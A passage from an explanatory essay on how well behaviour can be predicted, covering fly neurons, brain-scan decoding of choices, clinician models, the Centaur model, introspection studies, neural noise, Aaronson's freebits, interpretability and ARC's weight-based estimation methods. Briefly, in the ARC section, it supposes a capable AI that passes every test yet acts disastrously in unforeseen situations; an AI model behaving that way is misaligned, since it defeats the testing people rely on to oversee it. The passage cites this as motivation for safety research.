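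Gerit Linneweber, Bassem Hassan and colleagues traced another such difference to the brain in 2020. A group of visual neurons, the dorsal cluster neurons, grows differently on the left and right sides. The size of this asymmetry varies by chance during development and is not inherited. Flies with a larger asymmetry walked more directly towards an object. The link disappeared when the team silenced these neurons, and flies walked straighter when the team created an asymmetry artificially.

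A connectome from one fly contains only that fly's version of these neurons. To predict how directly another fly will walk, an observer would have to examine the other fly's brain, and even then would learn only its tendency over many walks.

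## Human choices: brain signals, past behaviour and self-report

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, so researchers cannot simulate a person's neurons as Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's. They can record signals from the person's brain, fit a model to the person's past choices, or ask how the person decides. None of these methods reveals the full algorithm, but any of them might support useful predictions.

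### Reading a button press from a brain scan

Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, tried to predict from brain activity which of two buttons a person would press, before the person knew. Volunteers lay in a scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. They then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided which button to press. In about nine trials out of ten, it was a letter from the last second before the press. Volunteers waited an average of about 22 seconds before pressing, which left a long stretch of brain activity to examine.

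The team used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. These changes lag several seconds behind the activity of the neurons. The analysis went like this:

1. Choose a small sphere of brain tissue and a moment before or after the press.
2. For each five-minute run, estimate the typical pattern of activity in that sphere for left presses and for right presses.
3. Train a classifier on nine of the ten runs to tell the left patterns from the right ones.
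4. Test it on the tenth run, and repeat until every run has served as the test.
5. Do the same for other spheres and other moments.

Two regions held information about the coming choice, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex, towards the back. Activity patterns there differed with the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because the blood signal lags behind neural activity, the neurons may have differed up to 10 seconds before the decision. The classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same group repeated the task with a stronger scanner and reached 57 per cent (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*).

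An accuracy of 60 per cent leaves nearly all of the uncertainty in place. If left and right are equally likely, someone with no information has a logarithmic score of −1, which means that she faces one bit of uncertainty. Someone who gives the decoder's answer a probability of 0.6 every time scores

0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ −0.97.

The decoder has removed about 0.03 of one bit. Over a hundred presses, she would be right about 60 times instead of 50.

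Even this overstates what the scanner could do. *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that the classifier worked on estimates that combined all the left presses or all the right presses in a run, not on single presses. Combining presses reduces noise, so accuracy for a single press would probably be lower. The researchers also had to know which presses were left and which were right before combining them, so they never predicted a press that had yet to happen.

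### Predicting a press from the one before

People who try to behave randomly usually switch between options too often. In *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, Lages and Jaworska (2012) asked whether this habit alone could produce the decoder's accuracy. They gave the button task to 20 students without scanning them, and trained a classifier to predict each press from the previous one.

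Soon's team had scanned only people who pressed the two buttons about equally often in a trial session. Among the 12 students who met the same standard, the classifier was right 61.6 per cent of the time. With 19 of the 20 students included, its accuracy fell to 55.4 per cent, which could have been luck. In a second experiment, in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, accuracy was 64.1 per cent.

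*Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) gives an example of how past choices can help predict the next one. Suppose somebody chooses subtraction (S) and addition (A) in the order S A A A S A S A S S. Each appears five times, as in a fair sequence. But the person switches at six of the nine opportunities, so an observer who always predicts a switch is right two thirds of the time.

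This matters for the brain scans because a region that holds some trace of the last press also holds information about the next one. The decoder might therefore have detected the previous press instead of a decision being prepared. Soon and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They pointed out that the informative patterns appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial had ended, that accuracy rose with time since the previous press, and that the decoder could not identify a press from activity during the following trial. Lages and Jaworska replied that traces of the previous press could still remain when the gap between presses was short, but agreed that their results were not enough to dismiss the brain findings.

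Allefeld and colleagues then checked the original volunteers and found that each person's previous choice predicted the next with an average accuracy of 64 per cent in the button task and 62 per cent in a later experiment on adding and subtracting. Accuracy varied widely between people, from 36 to 75 per cent in the button task. The researchers warned against comparing these figures directly with the decoder's, because theirs measured predictions of single choices and the decoder's did not. Predicting single choices is more useful for forecasting, though. The researchers also estimated that knowing the last two presses left about 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the next, so those two presses removed about twice as much uncertainty as the brain scans did.

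Lages, Boyle and Jaworska concluded that researchers should compare a decoder's accuracy with the accuracy of predictions from a person's habits, rather than with chance.

### Signals closer to the action

Decoding is much more accurate when electrodes are inside the brain and the person is about to act. In *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset* (2012), Maoz, Ye and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Each patient played a game against an experimenter in which both raised a hand after a five-second countdown, and the patient won ten cents if the hands differed. Half a second before the signal to move, a computer predicted the patient's choice and played a tone in one of the experimenter's ears to tell him which hand to raise.

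In live games with two patients, the computer was right 68 per cent of the time. When the team used more computing power to reanalyse recordings from seven patients, accuracy close to the signal reached 83 per cent, which removes about 0.34 of a bit of uncertainty. Accuracy rose to 92 per cent if the program could skip three trials out of ten. More than four seconds before the signal, it was about 65 per cent. The program had no record of the patient's earlier choices, although the patient's brain activity may have reflected them. Patients could also make up their minds during the countdown, so the best results may come from detecting a decision they had already made.

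*Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) reports that 48 of 50 neurons (96 per cent) recorded in one frontal region carried information about whether a person would choose an immediate or a delayed option. This doesn't mean that anyone could predict 96 per cent of the choices.

Other researchers have tried to predict when a person will move. Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman reported in 2011 that they could use the activity of 256 neurons to predict a movement with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 0.7 seconds before the person reported the urge to make it. Studies of this kind usually compare brain activity just before a movement with activity a few seconds earlier. Jeay-Bizot (2026), in *From intention to action*, argues that this comparison can create a false impression of early prediction, because brain signals drift slowly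 and so differ between any two moments far enough apart.

In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot instead showed people pictures that changed either when they pressed a key or automatically after a similar wait. A classifier could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart only from about a tenth of a second before the press. Reviewers objected that the experiment had only 15 participants and that failing to detect a weak early signal does not show that there is none. In another of Jeay-Bizot's experiments, the early signals before spontaneous choices did not differ with the option chosen.

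A related problem affects predictions of which option a person will choose. In *Predict or classify*, Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) simulated random decisions whose signals contained no predictive information about the outcome. They lined up the trials by when each one ended and trained ordinary classifiers on them. The classifiers beat chance long before the end. An observer watching a signal live can't line it up this way, because she doesn't know when the decision will come.

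### A formula that outperforms the clinician

A person's past choices are much easier to obtain than brain recordings, and a crude model of them can be surprisingly good. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), using the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists and trainees. Each had examined 11 questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

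For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula of the simplest kind:

rating = constant + w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₁ × score₁₁.

He chose the weights to reproduce the clinician's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the clinicians' ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses. Most of the formulas did better than the clinician they were modelled on. According to a 1974 summary by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, the average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

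The usual explanation is that clinicians are inconsistent. They get tired or distracted and may rate the same profile differently on another day, whereas the formula applies their average policy every time. Suppose a clinician's rating is the formula's output plus random error. If the formula's output has a correlation of 0.5 with the diagnoses and 0.8 with her ratings, her ratings have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the diagnoses. The formula predicts the diagnoses better than she does because it leaves out her errors, but for the same reason it cannot fully predict her next rating.

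Dawes and Corrigan also tried formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. These did almost as well as the fitted weights, with an average correlation of 0.30, and equal weights did better, at 0.34. Because such different weights give similar answers, the fitted formula's good predictions are weak evidence that the clinician uses those weights, or any weights at all.

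### Centaur

Goldberg needed a separate formula for every clinician, and each formula covered a single task. In *Centaur* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built one model to predict people's choices in many psychological experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains data from 160 experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The team wrote out each participant's session as text.

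They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept these weights fixed and trained additional ones, about 0.15 per cent as many. Training adjusted the added weights so that the model, given the instructions and everything that had happened earlier in the session, assigned higher probability to the words that recorded a person's choices.

The team held out a tenth of the participants for testing. On their choices, Centaur had an average logarithmic score of about −0.63 per choice, compared with −0.81 for specialised models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

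Predicting new people in familiar experiments is easier than predicting people in new experiments, so Binz and colleagues also changed the tasks. One test replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another gave people three options, where the training data had mostly offered two. A third used logical reasoning problems, which were absent from Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original Llama in all three tests.

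The dispute is mainly about what these results show about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recounts that Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal activity became more aligned with human data during training. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that prediction can serve as explanation only to a limited extent. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a similar complaint in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* and tested the model outside its training data. Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Someone relying on its record in the 160 experiments would have had no warning of this.

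Wei Liu and Nai Ding, of Zhejiang University, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. They removed the description of the task, or replaced it with an order to give one particular answer every time. In some tasks the model still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. It had presumably learned patterns in how one choice follows another, much like the classifier that predicts button presses. This makes its forecasts less trustworthy in experiments where changing the instructions would change what people do, though no less accurate in experiments that resemble the old ones.

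### People who answer the same question differently

Some of the error in any such model comes from people's inconsistency. The economists John Hey and Chris Orme asked volunteers a hundred questions, each a choice between two gambles, and repeated the questions on another day. The volunteers changed about a quarter of their answers.

This limits how accurately anyone can predict her choices. Suppose a person picks the first gamble with probability p each time she sees a question, independently of what she picked before. Her two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If this equals 0.25 for every question, then p is about 0.85 or about 0.15 for each one. An observer who always predicts the more likely answer will be right about 85 per cent of the time, and no other strategy does better.

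The limit is lower if the inconsistency is unevenly spread. If the person is completely consistent on half the questions and chooses at random on the other half, she again changes a quarter of her answers. The observer is then right on all of the first half but only half of the rest, or 75 per cent overall. Any other mixture gives a limit between 75 per cent and the figure for evenly spread inconsistency.

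The limit applies to an observer who knows only the person and the question. The changed answers may have causes the observer could measure, such as the person's mood or what he was thinking about a moment earlier. In the worm, recording three neurons removed much of the apparent randomness in its response to an odour. Similar recordings might raise the limit for people's answers, and for the moves of weak chess players, which Maia predicts only about half the time.

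### Asking people how they decide

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, challenged the idea that you can find out how people choose by asking them. In one experiment, passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, all of them identical. From left to right, the pairs drew 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. People explained their choices by the knit or feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

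In another experiment, students memorised word pairs and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across several pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students tended to say that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

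Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They thought people explain their own judgements by applying common beliefs about causes, so an outsider could explain them equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking students to judge a job applicant from a file. Details such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee in the interview varied between versions of the file. For most judgements, the students' reports of what had influenced them were closer to the guesses of people who had never seen the file than to the real effects. The exception was her intelligence, for which reports and guesses were both accurate.

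Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the stocking experiment asked people for something they could not have known. Each shopper chose only once, and the effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers. A shopper may also have compared the fabrics from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. She would then have been right that she had compared the fabrics, and position would have affected her choice only through the order of the comparisons.

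Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately what they are attending to at the time, but are unreliable when asked afterwards for causes they never attended to. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 in her head can say "144" and then "720" as she goes, and an observer can check these against the steps of the method. So she knows that part of her algorithm explicitly, though she can't say how she remembered that 4 times 6 is 24.

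Some explanations cannot be reports of the original decision. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. One man said he had chosen a woman because he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. This effect is known as choice blindness. The experiment shows that people can invent reasons without realising it, but not how often they do so when nobody has swapped the photographs.

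More recent work has found better self-knowledge by asking narrower questions. Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, had people make many choices between options that differed in several features. The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature, then asked the person to describe those weights. These descriptions matched the estimates fairly well. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found in 1989 that many students could also pick out their own weights from a list that included other people's. If the students had relied only on common beliefs about how people choose, they would have had no reason to prefer their own.

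An accurate report may still come from watching oneself choose rather than from any view of the process. The weights are also a behavioural model of the same form as Goldberg's, so a person who reports them correctly has told an observer roughly what could be learned from a long list of her choices. This is useful when no such list exists. It's a long way from source code, since very different processes in the brain could produce the same weights. (Researchers have since put similar questions to language models.)

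### Whether the noise in neurons averages out

Even an observer with a complete account of a person's brain would have to deal with noise. Heat makes a neuron's ion channels open and shut at random. If each of N channels is open with probability p, independently of the others, the share open at any moment has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). With p at one half, this is 5 percentage points for 100 channels and 0.05 percentage points for a million. The noise therefore mostly cancels in large neurons, but it may not in the thinnest nerve fibres. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that one channel opening by chance could set off a pulse in fibres narrower than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

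Many synapses in the cortex release no transmitter in response to a large share of the pulses that reach them. But a neuron can fire very consistently when its input is fixed. Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into rat neurons, and the neurons fired at nearly the same times on each repetition, often to within a millisecond.

A network of neurons can undo this averaging if it amplifies small differences. Michael London and colleagues (2010) added a single pulse to one neuron in a rat's cortex and estimated that this caused about 28 extra pulses among the neurons it connects to. They concluded that the cortex cannot rely much on the exact timing of pulses and probably uses average firing rates. An observer might then be able to predict the rates, though never the individual pulses, just as she can predict the long-run frequencies of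 the map x → 4x(1−x).

The random share of the variation is also easy to overestimate. *Where's the Noise?* (2015) describes a simulated network that contains no randomness. Its responses to the same stimulus vary in much the same way as a real brain's, and a simple classifier can predict both the responses and the network's decisions from the network's activity just before the stimulus.

Noise affects a choice more when the options are close in value. A person offered either £10 or £20 will take the £20 regardless of small random changes in a few of her ion channels. In the button task, volunteers had no reason to prefer left or right, so a small fluctuation could have decided which button they pressed. Experiments on "free" choices may therefore make people seem less predictable than they are when something is at stake.

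### Aaronson's argument about copying a brain

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a stricter limit in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He did not require a predictor to name every choice correctly. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the probabilities exactly, and Aaronson thought that a machine that gave equally good probabilities for a person's choices would have predicted the person in the sense that matters. Ordinary noise is therefore no obstacle. He asked whether there might be uncertainty to which nobody can attach a justified probability, which economists call Knightian after Frank Knight. His argument has four steps:

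1. A detailed forecast for one particular person requires that person's brain state, and not only a model of people in general.
2. The brain may amplify microscopic events, such as the opening of one ion channel, until they affect what the person does.
3. The state of these microscopic parts is a quantum state, and no machine can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state instead would generally disturb it.
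4. Some of these states may go back to the beginning of the universe without anything having recorded them on the way. In that case, nobody could know enough about their origin to give them probabilities. Aaronson called them freebits.

The third step is the no-cloning theorem, an established result with a short proof. Suppose a machine copies a quantum bit, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. A quantum bit can also be in a combination of the two, written 0 + 1 if we leave out scaling factors. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine turns 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two independent copies of 0 + 1 would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, which is a different state. So the machine can't copy every state.

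Computer programs avoid this problem because they depend only on whether each bit is 0 or 1, and a machine can copy bits any number of times. Everything in a brain that matters to behaviour may be copyable in the same way. The theorem doesn't prevent measuring how neurons connect or how strong a synapse is. If these largely settle what a person will do, a good enough copy needs no quantum detail. Aaronson accepted that this is a question for experiment and offered his proposal as speculation. A scanner that produced calibrated forecasts of individual people's behaviour would refute the proposal.

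The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum combinations of states in neurons would break down in less than a ten-trillionth of a second, far too quickly to play a part in thinking. This is a strong objection to theories that treat the brain as a quantum computer, but not to Aaronson's argument, which depends only on the amplification of small events. The fourth step looks weaker. Molecules in a warm brain collide constantly, and biologists describe the opening of ion channels with ordinary probabilities that fit their measurements. If those probabilities are all there is to know, the noise makes people hard to predict exactly, but calibrated forecasts are still possible.

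Aaronson also discussed an objection in which a computer program's decisions depend partly on the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil is unpredictable, so is the combined system, yet it seems odd to credit the program with any special freedom. He replied that an observer can separate the two, copy the program exactly, and treat the gerbil as an outside input. Nobody knows whether the brain has a similar boundary between the part that computes and the part that supplies the noise.

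## Trained neural networks whose every weight is known

A trained neural network's weights are numbers in a file, so a researcher can copy the network exactly, read every weight, record every signal while it runs, and change one number and run it again. The training procedure is also known, because people wrote it. It starts from random weights, measures the network's error on examples, and repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about this process is hidden, and they think the obstacle to a theory is complexity.

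But nobody specifies what any of the weights are for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Training resembles Thompson's genetic algorithm in this respect, because both favour any change that improves the score. Although a trained network is as easy to run as a program, explaining it is therefore more like explaining an evolved circuit or a brain.

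The position of a weight in the file also means very little. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons can be arranged in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways. The rearranged networks all give the same output for every possible input, unlike the crab circuits that shared a rhythm but behaved differently in the heat.

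Anyone can find a network's output for one input by running the network. Knowing the mechanism helps with questions that a few runs can't answer, such as how often a rare failure will occur or what the network will do after someone alters it.

### A network that adds by trigonometry

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 100 + 20 is 7, because the count returns to 0 after 112. The network was a transformer, the design most language models use, but with a single layer. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those sums while failing on the rest, and began to get the others right only after thousands more training steps.

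The finished network adds a and b like this:

1. It places each number on a circle. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a then sits at the angle wa, and the network stores the coordinates cos wa and sin wa.
2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers and combines the products, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine. This gives the point for a + b.
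3. It scores every possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which it gets from the point for a + b by the same kind of formula.
4. It does this for several values of k, adds up the scores, and gives the answer with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 reaches 1 only when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably from the right answer. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −1.97.

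Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies from its output ruined its performance, and removing everything else slightly improved it. They also used the account to study how the network had learned. Its accuracy on new sums had given no warning before it suddenly jumped, but measurements based on the five frequencies showed that the trigonometric method had been forming gradually long before then.

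A very similar network can learn another method. For *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained transformers whose attention to each number was fixed. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but then take the midpoint of the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and that of 7 and 9 lies directly opposite, towards 8 o'clock. Since 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both come to 4 on a clock, the network has to give the same answer for opposite slices of the circle, hence the "pizza" in the title.

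The two methods predict different weaknesses. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which points nowhere. In the pizza method, the score for an answer is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c),

so the network has a weak signal whenever a and b lie nearly opposite each other, and must rely on circles with other frequencies. The first method has no such weak spots. An observer who tested only whether the answers were right could easily miss the difference, and one who assumed that every network trained on this task works like Nanda's would predict the wrong weak spots. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, the networks agree at a higher level of description and differ below it, much as two cash registers can.

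### What researchers can trace in larger models

Researchers call this kind of reverse engineering mechanistic interpretability. Language models are harder to reverse-engineer, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to break the model's activity into "features" that are easier to recognise, such as a feature for a particular word or topic.

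Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used such features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active before the second line began. When the team replaced the planned word with another, the model ended the line with the new word in about 70 per cent of the poems they tried. Someone who had only read the model's poems could not have predicted the effect of that change.

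But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their traces gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each trace covers a single prompt. The traces also run through a substitute network built from features, and in a companion paper on the method, the best substitute for a smaller model chose the same next word as that model only about half the time.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn against two mistakes that neuroscientists also made. One is assuming that a system uses information just because a researcher can detect it there. The other is assuming that a part performs whatever function is lost without it. In zebra finches, silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. Similarly, when researchers remove some of a language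 model's attention heads (the parts that carry information between words), later parts partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Someone who predicted the damage from the removed heads alone would often overestimate it.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

It is hard to tell how much of a network an account like Nanda's captures. Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They turn an explanation into a proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs, then check how much computation the proof needs and how high a share it guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a checking program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The bound is still true if the explanation is bad, but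 it is weaker.

They tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. Running the network on all of them is a valid proof that requires no understanding of how it works. But if a researcher finds that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, she can group the lists by their largest number, their next largest and the number in the last position, where the network produces its answer. This leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, groups, and she only has to bound the worst case in each.

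Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and explanations closer to the real mechanism gave better guarantees. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to test two conflicting published explanations of networks trained to combine shuffles of five objects. Neither explanation could guarantee any useful accuracy. A new explanation led to a proof that took 30 per cent of the time needed to run every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks.

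These networks are tiny, and Gross and colleagues found an obstacle that gets worse with size. An explanation captures the main pattern in the weights and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. If the remainder contributes 100 small errors, each +1 or −1, a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, for a total of 100. If their signs are unrelated, the total will usually be within about 20 of zero. The worst-case allowances accumulate from one part of the network to the next until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour.

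### Averaging over inputs without running any

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, published a method in May 2026 that estimates a network's average output from its weights alone. The usual approach is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs.

A single unit shows what a calculation can save. Many artificial neurons output max(0, z), which means that they pass on a positive signal z and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is

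∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

An observer can estimate the same number by drawing values of z and averaging the outputs. The output has a mean square of ½, because half the draws are negative and count as zero, so its variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The average of N draws has a standard error of √(0.341/N). Reducing this to 0.001 takes about 341,000 draws.

The second layer is harder. Suppose two such units have independent inputs, and a third unit receives 0.6 times the first output minus 0.8 times the second. Its input has a mean of −0.2 × 0.399 = −0.080 and a variance of (0.36 + 0.64) × 0.341 = 0.341. If this input followed a bell curve, the third unit's average output would be 0.195. The exact average is 0.160, because a mixture of only two signals, each of which is zero half the time, doesn't look much like a bell curve. Correcting for its lopsidedness and the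 weight of its tails improves the estimate to 0.180. In a wide layer, where each unit adds up hundreds of signals, the bell curve is a much better starting point.

Statisticians describe such corrections with cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of signals are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. The third and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve and are all zero if there are none. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass cumulants through a network layer by layer:

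1. Choose the highest order K to keep track of. Begin with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other cumulants.
2. At each set of connections, combine the cumulants according to the weights. Means combine with one weight each, covariances with two, third-order cumulants with three, and so on. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each layer of units, replace max(0, z) by the first few terms of a series of polynomials suited to the bell curve, and use them to work out the cumulants of the outputs.
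4. At the end, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

Wu and colleagues had to treat cumulants separately when the same unit appears in them more than once. Two different units in a wide layer are only weakly correlated, so a few terms of the series are enough for them, but a unit's correlation with itself is 1 however wide the layer is. When the team left out this separate treatment, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

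### How much the method gains

If each layer has n units and the observer will accept an error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run uses n² weights per layer and she needs about 1/ε² runs. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times less. This holds for random networks of fixed depth as the width grows, provided ε is no larger than about 1/n. The proof covers units whose response is a polynomial, and the team expects it to extend to other kinds of unit.

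A theorem about very wide networks doesn't establish what happens at ordinary widths, so the team also tested networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the method's mean squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method is often slower than sampling in actual running time, because nobody has tried hard to make it run efficiently.

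The new method's advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that each output was 1 if its signal exceeded a high threshold and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of crossing the threshold. They allowed the method about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. If an event has a probability of 1 in 569,500, then 99 out of 100 sets of 5,695 samples would contain no such event and give an estimate of zero, while the other set would contain one and give an estimate 100 times too high. For events this rare, the new method's typical error was under 30 per cent. It was more accurate than all the alternatives the team tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than this.

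ARC wants such estimates because a capable AI system might behave well in every test and still do something disastrous in a situation no tester thought of. In principle, an estimate from the weights could reveal the danger before anyone saw an example of it.

### Why trained networks are harder

The method relies on random weights, which keep the distribution of signals close to a bell curve. Training can make particular high-order departures from that curve important, and the method would need a way to pick out which to follow from an enormous number of possibilities. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned.

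They conjecture that the difficulty can be overcome. They claim that reasoning about a mechanism can match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour, as long as the reasoner also has the record of how training or selection produced the parameters. Eric Neyman and colleagues had made this claim the year before in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. The intuition is that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They admit that the claim is bold. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of different strategies, without having the networks play. Elo ratings estimate this from game results alone.

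Cryptography gives a reason to want a record of a network's training as well as its weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its text reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, reading them would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched the algorithm form during training might still understand it. An ARC researcher made this argument in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the group's work. He acknowledged that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and wrote that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

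ARC also says that good estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained networks, and that its methods break down as random networks get deeper. It has set up a public contest to improve these methods. The second phase uses random networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Giving the weights to a language model

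A language model can take in far more numbers than a person can, so it might be able to work out what a network does from its weights when people can't. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises results that Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in November 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this for small networks. From the weights alone, Astra named the computer game each of four networks had learned to play. It also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

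According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra also wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of Breakout, and did so without running any code. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million steps of ordinary training. Astra must have predicted fairly well how its weights would behave, but it could choose each one for a purpose, as a chip designer would. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) notes that in a network trained the usual way, no one can explain why any single weight has its value.

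Reading a trained network may therefore be a different skill, and a correct answer can come from a lucky guess about the network's origin. Takehi and colleagues had told Astra what each input to the game networks represented. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave less help to another model, Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, gave Claude the weights as text, and asked what the networks had learned. He ran most tests only once. Several involved CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal.

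| What the network had learned | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
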